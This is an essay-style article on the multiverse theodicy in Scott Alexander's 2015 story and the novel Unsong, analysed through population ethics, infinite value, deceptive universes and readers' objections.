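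Alexander's God can reply more simply by rejecting Universe Mere Addition Failure. Total utilitarianism implies that adding a universe with more happiness than suffering always makes things better. He then has to accept that the ten thousand flawed universes are better than the ten perfect ones, unless another theory of population ethics lets him avoid this conclusion and still gives him a reason to create our universe.

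### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks Parfit's argument is sound. He begins with a million people at welfare level 100, for a total of 100 million. Next he raises each of them to 101 and adds 99 million people at level 1, which brings the total to 200 million. Finally he puts all 100 million people at level 3, for a total of 300 million. The original people also gain in the first step, so even someone who gives no weight to the newcomers should approve of it. Huemer supports this step with the principle that one world is better than another if everybody who would exist in either has a self-interested reason to prefer it. God argues in much the same way when he tells Job that both of them would prefer a being with Job's life history to exist.

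Huemer also tries to explain why the conclusion seems wrong. People imagine living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more, which ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at large numbers. He tells a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relaxes when he learns he had misheard it as five million. If people can't feel the difference between those numbers, their gut reactions to the number of universes God has made aren't very trustworthy.

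Other defenders say that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Alexander estimated from the survey figures that such a life might be like that of an American on $15,000 a year, near the threshold for a diagnosis of depression. Li and Saad point out that this defence can undermine the theodicy, because if a universe must be much better than we supposed to be worth creating, ours may not be good enough.

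Huemer's argument doesn't raise the standard a universe must meet to be worth creating, so God could adopt it and keep our universe. Li and Saad consider this a last resort, but they allow that anyone who accepts it can read their argument as only showing what the theodicy commits a believer to. That commitment adds little for a God who has already said he wants as much happiness as possible.

### Denying that new people make things better

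Under person-affecting views, adding flawed universes doesn't make things better. On a standard version, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and existence can't be better for a person than never existing. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

If so, creating Job did no good for Job or the world, and God loses his reason for creating him. Li and Saad observe that no universe would then be worth creating. God may have done nothing wrong by making ours, but that defense would hold equally well if ours were the only universe, so the multiverse adds nothing to it.

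The neutrality is also hard to state consistently. Greaves, following the philosopher John Broome, imagines adding a person at well-being level 5, or the same person at level 100. If each addition leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two results must be equally good, but the person is better off at level 100.

Alexander chose something close to this view in 2022. In his review he refused to move from the original world of 5 billion happy people, and in the follow-up he settled on a rule that it is wrong to create people with lives below zero and morally neutral to create people with lives above it. Under that rule, happy lives would give God no reason to create a universe, and a single life below zero would make creating it wrong. According to survey figures in the same post, about a tenth of the people in our universe have lives below zero. Alexander did not apply the rule to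 his theodicy, but it rules out creating Job's universe.

### Averages and diminishing returns

If only the average matters, ten perfect universes are better than eleven that include ours, and the argument fails at its first step. Adding our universe would improve the collection only if the others had a lower average than ours. Li and Saad conclude that explaining its creation this way would require supposing that we live in the best universe God made, which makes the problem of evil worse. Averaging is also hard to believe in itself. Alexander imagines 5 billion people in hell, each with a welfare of −100. Adding 5 billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, so on this view it is an improvement.

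A compromise gives extra universes less and less weight as their number grows. Greaves describes a version that multiplies the average by a function of population size which rises steadily but levels off. Suppose the multiplier for N universes is 100N/(N + 100), which is close to N when N is small and never reaches 100. Ten perfect universes are then worth about 909. Universes at 1.1 can never be worth more than 110 in total, however many there are, so God escapes the Repugnant Conclusion. But adding ours to the perfect ten lowers their value to about 902. For the addition to be an improvement, God would need a multiplier that kept the value close to a plain sum at that point, and then the argument would start again.

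The size of God's creation makes this problem worse for God. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) shows that when a choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected, many theories that don't simply add up value rank the options as an additive theory would. Under averaging, for example, if N universes have an average value of m, adding one worth w changes the average by (w − m)/(N + 1), which is an improvement only if w exceeds m. By the time God reaches Job's universe, he has made a vast number of better ones, and m is far above 1.

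One form of diminishing returns would let God keep mere addition and still avoid the conclusion. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised it as a counterexample but didn't endorse it. It ranks the good universes from best to worst and divides each one's value by a larger number than the last. If the divisor starts at 1 and grows by 10% each time, ten perfect universes are worth about 676, and adding ours contributes another 0.4. Infinitely many universes at 1.1 would be worth only about 12 in total. The levelling step fails, because eleven universes at 92 are worth only about 657, less than the ten perfect ones plus ours.

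The drawback is that this theory favors inequality. Suppose the same formula applies to two people, one at 100 and one at 20. Moving both to 61 counts as a loss, even though their total rises from 120 to 122. Li and Saad set this theory aside in a footnote, but it would answer their argument if God could accept its preference for inequality. It would still give him little reason to create Job, because so many better universes rank ahead of ours that ours would have practically zero weight.

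### Raising the bar

On a critical-level theory, a universe improves the world only if its value exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 5, our universe contributes 1 − 5 = −4, so God shouldn't create it. If the threshold is 0.5, ours contributes 0.5, but then ten thousand universes at 1.1 contribute 6,000, while ten perfect ones contribute only 995. Li and Saad think every threshold leads to one of these problems. All the universes in their argument are at least as good as ours, so if the threshold is low enough for ours to improve the world, it is low enough for the others too.

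A high threshold can also imply that God would do better to create one universe of net misery than ten that are slightly good. If the threshold is 5, adding one universe worth −10 lowers the total by 15, while adding ten universes worth 1 each lowers it by 40. Population ethicists call the equivalent result for people the Sadistic Conclusion. Averaging can lead to it too.

*Population Ethics* describes a way around this that replaces the single threshold with a range. On this view, adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. If the same applied to universes and ours fell within the range, God would do nothing wrong by creating it, but he would also have no reason to create it.

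The alternatives in population ethics all have counterintuitive implications too. Greaves reviews proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems obvious, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and not treating equality as bad. A philosopher thinking only about human populations can give up whichever condition seems least secure, but God has fewer options, because the theory he follows must also give him a reason to have made our universe.

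### Infinite value

The totals so far have been finite. If God creates infinitely many happy universes, as Pittard allows, the total is already infinite, so ordinary addition gives him no reason to create ours as well or to avoid creating a hellish one.

It also gives humans no reason to do anything. Li and Saad note that in a world of infinite value, peace on Earth would make the total no higher than genocide would, a problem Bostrom had called infinitary paralysis. Averages are no more reliable, because they depend on the order in which the universes are counted. With infinitely many universes at 100 and infinitely many at 1, counting them alternately gives an average of 50.5, while counting two at 100 for every one at 1 gives 67.

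Some philosophers avoid the paralysis by comparing infinite worlds part by part. If two worlds match except that one also contains our universe, only our universe matters to the comparison, and having more happiness than suffering counts in its favour. This restores God's reason to create it. But he can also be blamed again for creating any universe that makes things worse, so Li and Saad's direct argument can apply to infinite worlds as well.

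In the 2015 story, God doesn't need any of this because he ran out of perfect universes to create. Their combined happiness is therefore finite, provided that he doesn't count duplicates and no single universe contains infinite happiness.

*Unsong* breaks the second condition when God promises Job's soul eternal bliss. If happiness adds up over endless time, one saved soul makes a universe's total infinite, and no finite amount of suffering can change that. If the novel's Hell were also eternal, the total would combine infinite happiness with infinite suffering and be undefined, so God could not have reached his verdict of "good on net" by adding them up. But if Hell ends, as he tells Ana it must, and the bliss does not, any universe with one soul in eternal bliss and only finite suffering passes the net test, whatever happens to everyone else in it.

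## Responses from readers and philosophers

Chapter 71 of *Unsong* went online in May 2017 and drew 527 comments, many of them about puns and predictions for the finale. The commenters had followed a serial novel for seventy chapters, and several already knew the 2015 story, so their opinions are weak evidence of what other readers would think. But together they raised most of the objections that philosophers have made.

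Clayton Smith, an atheist and former Christian, called Alexander's theodicy the only interesting answer to the problem of evil he had heard. A Christian called hnau was disappointed, having heard apologists use almost the same argument. Timothy Scriven thought it one of a handful of startlingly new solutions in thousands of years. TheAncientGeek and Brady disagreed and recommended Arthur Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being*, a 1936 history of the idea that creation contains every grade of being from the highest to the lowest.

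Pittard also traces the idea back to Augustine and Aquinas. Augustine answered people who thought God should have made something better by saying that God had made that too. He wrote that wanting nothing lower to exist was like looking at the heavens and wishing the earth did not exist. Aquinas held that an angel and a stone make a better world than two angels. But he valued variety for its own sake, while Alexander's God needs it only so that happy people count separately.

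The most persistent critic in the *Unsong* thread, dsp, said the argument could persuade only utilitarians, because God never explains why he should care about the net goodness of each universe. Months later LupoCani replied that the problem of evil starts from a God who is good and wants to create good things, so a theodicy doesn't have to prove that he should. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that a good God would measure goodness by adding up happiness.

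The title of a 2018 Qualia Computing blog post, *What If God Were a Closed Individualist Presentist Hedonistic Utilitarian*, lists the story's assumptions. The full title also gives God "an Information-Theoretic Identity of Indiscernibles Ontology", which refers to his refusal to count copies. A hedonistic utilitarian counts only pleasure and pain. Closed individualism is the view that each person is a separate subject from birth to death. God must assume something like it when he tells Job that unmaking this universe would kill Job. If all experience belonged to a single subject, Job would already be on one of the lotus thrones. Presentism, the view that only the present exists, is harder to reconcile with the story, because God adds up whole lifetimes, which makes more sense if the past and future are as real as the present.

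The post only quotes chapter 18 of the novel and links to "Answer to Job". In the quoted passage, the narrator interprets a Passover song about a father who buys a goat for two silver coins. The narrator says that the goat is evil, and that God buys it because anything other than God is imperfect and therefore partly evil. Chapter 71 contradicts this, because in that chapter God has made worlds of nothing but bliss.

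### Lives not worth living

In the 2015 story, Job suggests that people with lives not worth living could have been p-zombies, who feel nothing. God won't say whether they are. He tells Job that the answer makes no difference to theodicy, because Job has no evidence that God didn't take whichever course is better.

The possibility of zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing, gives a defender of God a reply to anyone who only observes a beggar's suffering. If it is better to make zombies, the beggar may be one, and nobody is suffering. If it is better to make real beggars, God was right to make this one. Either way, the beggar's behavior is not evidence against God. But this reply doesn't work against the beggar himself or Job, because each knows whether he is in pain.

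Job's own case proves less than he thinks. It shows that God chose real suffering for him, but that choice was cruel only if a zombie Job would have been better, and God has left that open. The worry that zombies would turn charity into a lie hardly applies to the biblical Job, because his friends mostly lectured him instead of helping. Job also can't prove to others that he really suffers, since a zombie Job would make the same speech.

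Job says that by now he would prefer never to have been born. God's rule applies to whole lives, though, and Job was very happy until the last couple of years. Fifty years at +1 and two at −10 still total +30. But God began by asking Job whether he liked existing, so God can't disregard Job's opinion when it is unfavourable.

An *Unsong* reader called hrdn doubted that such opinions were worth much, because evolution made animals want to live whether or not their lives are good. According to dsp, God chose a seed in which evolution would turn out that way, and he doesn't plant universes whose creatures would rather not exist. This makes the problem worse, because if God selects creatures for wanting to exist, their wanting to is poor evidence that their lives go well.

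God's "Hmmmmmmmm" and the doubling of Job's fortune could mean that Job has found a mistake and God is settling with him out of court. Two days before the story appeared, Alexander posted a tweet in which God tells Job from the whirlwind that "mistakes were made". Slate Star Codex Abridged prints the tweet beneath the story.

God may instead be applying his own rule. If the boils had brought Job's lifetime total down to −5, he would need more than 5 units of happiness before he died, and the cure and the money could supply them. On this reading, Job's recovery was always part of the life God chose to create, and God made no mistake. The text allows both readings, but the first explains the "Hmmmmmmmm" better, because a God who had planned the cure could have told Job to wait.

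Under either reading, God cures Job but doesn't help the other people Job asked about, who remain an acceptable minority. Job's new children may restore the total, but they don't bring back the family he lost.

Alexander removed this exchange from the 2017 version. When God asks Job whether he would rather be "void and emptiness", Job says no and never changes his mind. Ana instead complains on behalf of people who would be better off not existing, specifically the damned.

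In the comments, hnau argued that a theodicy fails if it treats evil as a means to an end, and cited Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who refuses to take part in any divine plan that includes suffering, even for a greater good. Simon_Jester replied that Ivan would have to reject the free-will defence too, because a God who gives people freedom knowing they will misuse it also accepts evil for the sake of something better. The reply shows that hnau's preferred theodicy has the same problem, but it doesn't give Ivan a reason to change his mind.

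R Flaum objected to creating even happy people, and compared creating someone in order to make them happy to giving someone cancer in order to cure it. Marvy asked whether R Flaum would bring humanity back if the population had shrunk slowly, without making anyone unhappy, until the last person died peacefully in bed. R Flaum said no, arguing that what matters is satisfying desires and that people who never exist don't have any. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that many living people strongly want there to be future generations. God could give a similar answer. Job had no desires before God created him, but God says that he himself wanted Job to exist.

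### Universes barely worth having

A reader called dsotm imagined two perfectly happy universes that are identical except that somebody stubs a toe in one of them, and asked how a stubbed toe could make all that happiness count a second time. JB answered that metaphysics works this way in the story, and that nobody can test it by experiment.

The objection is stronger against the novel than against the 2015 story. Suppose that each universe contains a billion people with lifetime totals of +10. In the novel, a different seed makes a different universe, so God can add almost 10 billion units of happiness by creating a second universe in which someone stubs a toe. In the 2015 story, God counts minds, and people who never hear about the toe are the same people in both universes. The second universe therefore adds only the person who stubbed the toe, whose total is slightly below 10, and anyone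 who heard about it.

JB also pointed out that even if God could make endless copies of the universe without the stubbed toe, he would still have to decide whether to create the universe with it as well. Pittard makes the same reply to Monton, who had argued that God should duplicate a good universe instead of creating a flawed one. Monton's argument works only if God has to choose between the two, but God can decide all at once how many universes of each type to create, and making one never prevents him from making another. Similarly, it would be odd to criticise a man for smiling at a toddler in a grocery store because he could have given money to an orphanage, since he can do both.

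Dirdle, another *Unsong* reader, thought that if God creates every universe with more good than evil, we should expect the good and evil in ours to be almost equal, since there are many more ways for a universe to be nearly balanced than to be very good. Dirdle considered this a strength of the theodicy because it explains why there is so much evil.

A geometric example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the possible universes fill a ball evenly. One direction measures how good a universe is, with zero at the centre, and the other directions measure everything else about it. God creates the good half. In three dimensions, about 15% of the universes in that half are less than a tenth as good as the best one. In 100 dimensions the share is more than two thirds, and in 1,000 dimensions it is about 99.8%.

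This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates can't add up to more than the square of the radius. Goodness is one of 1,000 coordinates, so a typical coordinate is only about 3% of the radius.

The result depends on putting zero at the centre. If the average possible universe were better than nothing by a fifth of the radius, then in 1,000 dimensions almost every possible universe would be worth creating, and few would be near zero. If the average were below zero, the universes God created would be even closer to zero. *Unsong* suggests the second case, at least for the region around Job's universe, where every other seed would have grown into an abomination.

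Another commenter, LHC, argued that there is no negative utility, only utility that gets closer and closer to zero. Every universe containing someone new would then be worth creating, and the typical created universe could be a terrible place to live.

A universe near zero could contain a million units of joy and 999,999 of misery, which sounds more like ours than a universe of mild contentment does. But Dirdle also pointed out that a God who wanted as much evil as possible would create the other half of the ball, and in 1,000 dimensions 99.8% of that half is also close to zero. People in a universe slightly above zero would have trouble telling it from one slightly below, so the mixture of good and evil around us is almost as good evidence for a malevolent creator as for a benevolent one.

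### Universes full of deceived people

Sniffnoy thought the garden in the 2017 version was inconsistent with an all-powerful God. God says that nothing else good could grow near Job's universe, but Sniffnoy argued that he could cure the boils and then prevent any bad consequences. Sniffnoy imagined a bubble around Job that lasts as long as his illness. Inside it, Job is healthy and his neighbours seem to treat him normally, while everyone outside sees a man covered in boils. When the bubble disappears, Job remembers having had boils, and history continues as before.

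The reader dsp argued that a universe with a bubble would not be close to Job's at all, because God measures the distance between seeds and the bubble would require a very different seed. Marvy objected that if God made bubbles for enough people, everyone would be living a lie.

Pittard argues that if God creates universes by such lax standards, we should expect many of them to be deceptive. A universe could be good overall even if it began five years ago, complete with fossils and false memories, even if its laws of physics will fail at midnight, or even if most of its people behave normally but aren't conscious. Each of these universes might contain someone whose recent experience is exactly like yours.

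Pittard argues that there are many more ways for your beliefs to be badly wrong than broadly right. They are right only if the universe is billions of years old, its laws continue to hold and the people around you are conscious, and they are wrong if any one of these is false. He admits that he can't show this by counting universes, since there are infinitely many of both kinds. He compares the situation to being told that an alien object is either red and furry, or not furry and either blue, green or yellow. If you know nothing else, you should bet on the second. By the same reasoning, believers in this kind of God should think that they are probably deceived.

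Pittard also describes a scheme much like Job's zombie suggestion. God could switch off people's consciousness whenever they were about to suffer pointlessly, then give them false memories of the pain. They would have the same opportunities for courage and compassion, and nobody would suffer. The philosopher Todd DeRose has proposed this kind of deception as a defence against the argument from evil. Pittard thinks theism would face a serious problem if such deception were reasonably probable.

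In the *Unsong* comments, Wertsir had made a similar argument about God himself. If every good universe exists, many of them must contain lesser gods who believe they are supreme. The voice Ana hears would then probably belong to one of these gods, so she shouldn't trust it. But if she doesn't trust the voice, she loses her reason for thinking that every good universe exists.

The problem remains without God. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objected that most observers in Tegmark's mathematical multiverse would be Boltzmann brains, isolated brains that form by chance with false memories.

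Pittard considers several replies for believers:

- God might have a moral rule against deceiving people. Pittard doubts it, and imagines a woman called Jill who learns in the afterlife that her universe was only five years old. God can tell her that she would not have existed otherwise, which is also what he tells Job.
- Deceptive universes might spoil the beauty of the whole collection, as Pittard's doodles would if they hung beside the *Mona Lisa*. But the universes are not side by side, and a beautiful group of them stays beautiful whatever else exists.
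- God might want each creature to be special to him, which would be difficult if it had countless near-duplicates. He would then have to choose between similar universes, and would usually prefer the honest ones.
- God might want to be friends with his creatures. Friendship requires well-founded trust, and nobody could have good reason to trust a God who radically deceives people elsewhere.

Pittard finds a combination of the last two most promising. But under that combination, God leaves out some universes whose happiness exceeds their suffering, so he no longer follows the rule he describes to Job.

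The last reply is also difficult for Alexander's God in particular. In 2015 he treats deception as a disadvantage to be weighed against others, and in *Unsong* he keeps Job in the dark and then tells him to give a false account of their conversation. (It isn't useless advice, as a reader called Diadem noticed. Anyone who wants to hear God's answer in the novel has to "go fish", because the way to reach Metatron is to chase Leviathan.)

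The God of Alexander's 2015 story could partly answer this objection with the computational theory of identity. If everyone around you were a zombie, but your experiences from birth to death matched those of someone in a universe where other people are conscious, you and that person would be the same person. The zombie universe would add nobody, so God would have no reason to create it. This doesn't rule out a universe that is five years old or one that ends at midnight. Lives there would be shorter than the matching lives in a normal universe, so they would belong to different people, and God would want to create them if they were happy.

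### Reasons to prevent evil

Ana's cousin Erica would rather ask for the secret Name than for an explanation of evil, because even a perfect explanation would leave "as much evil as ever". She thinks anyone with the chance to fix the world has a duty to take it. God's explanation turns out to contain the Name, so a reader, Macbi, concluded that the cousins had been "arguing about which way to ask the same question".

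If God has already created every net-positive universe, as the theodicy claims, it isn't obvious why anyone should try to improve this one. Decius suggested in the *Unsong* comments that God would never have created Ana's universe if she were going to be too late to keep its value positive. Someone might conclude from this that they can relax, since the universe exists and must therefore turn out well.

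It would be a mistake to treat the guarantee of a net-positive universe as a reason not to do good. Suppose a universe comes to +5, but only because a doctor goes to work and saves a patient, which is worth 8. If she had stayed at home, the total would have been −3, and God would not have created that universe. The positive total depends on her going to work, so she can't use it as a reason to stay at home.

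Most decisions are less critical. If the universe's total is about +500 whether or not she saves the patient, God creates both versions. She still has Lewis's reason to care about the patient in front of her, but saving him adds nothing to the sum across all universes.

Pittard distinguishes plans for universes from complete histories, and God might avoid this problem by choosing plans. A plan sets the starting conditions, the laws and the circumstances in which God will intervene, and it can leave the rest to chance or to free creatures. If God doesn't know in advance what the doctor will do, he hasn't already decided whether the patient lives, and the doctor's choice can add happiness that his plan didn't guarantee.

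God would then be creating universes for their expected value, and some would turn out worse than nothing, so he could no longer promise Job that this one is good on balance. The God of Alexander's 2015 story could not create universes this way anyway, because he says he set out to create a being with Job's exact life history.
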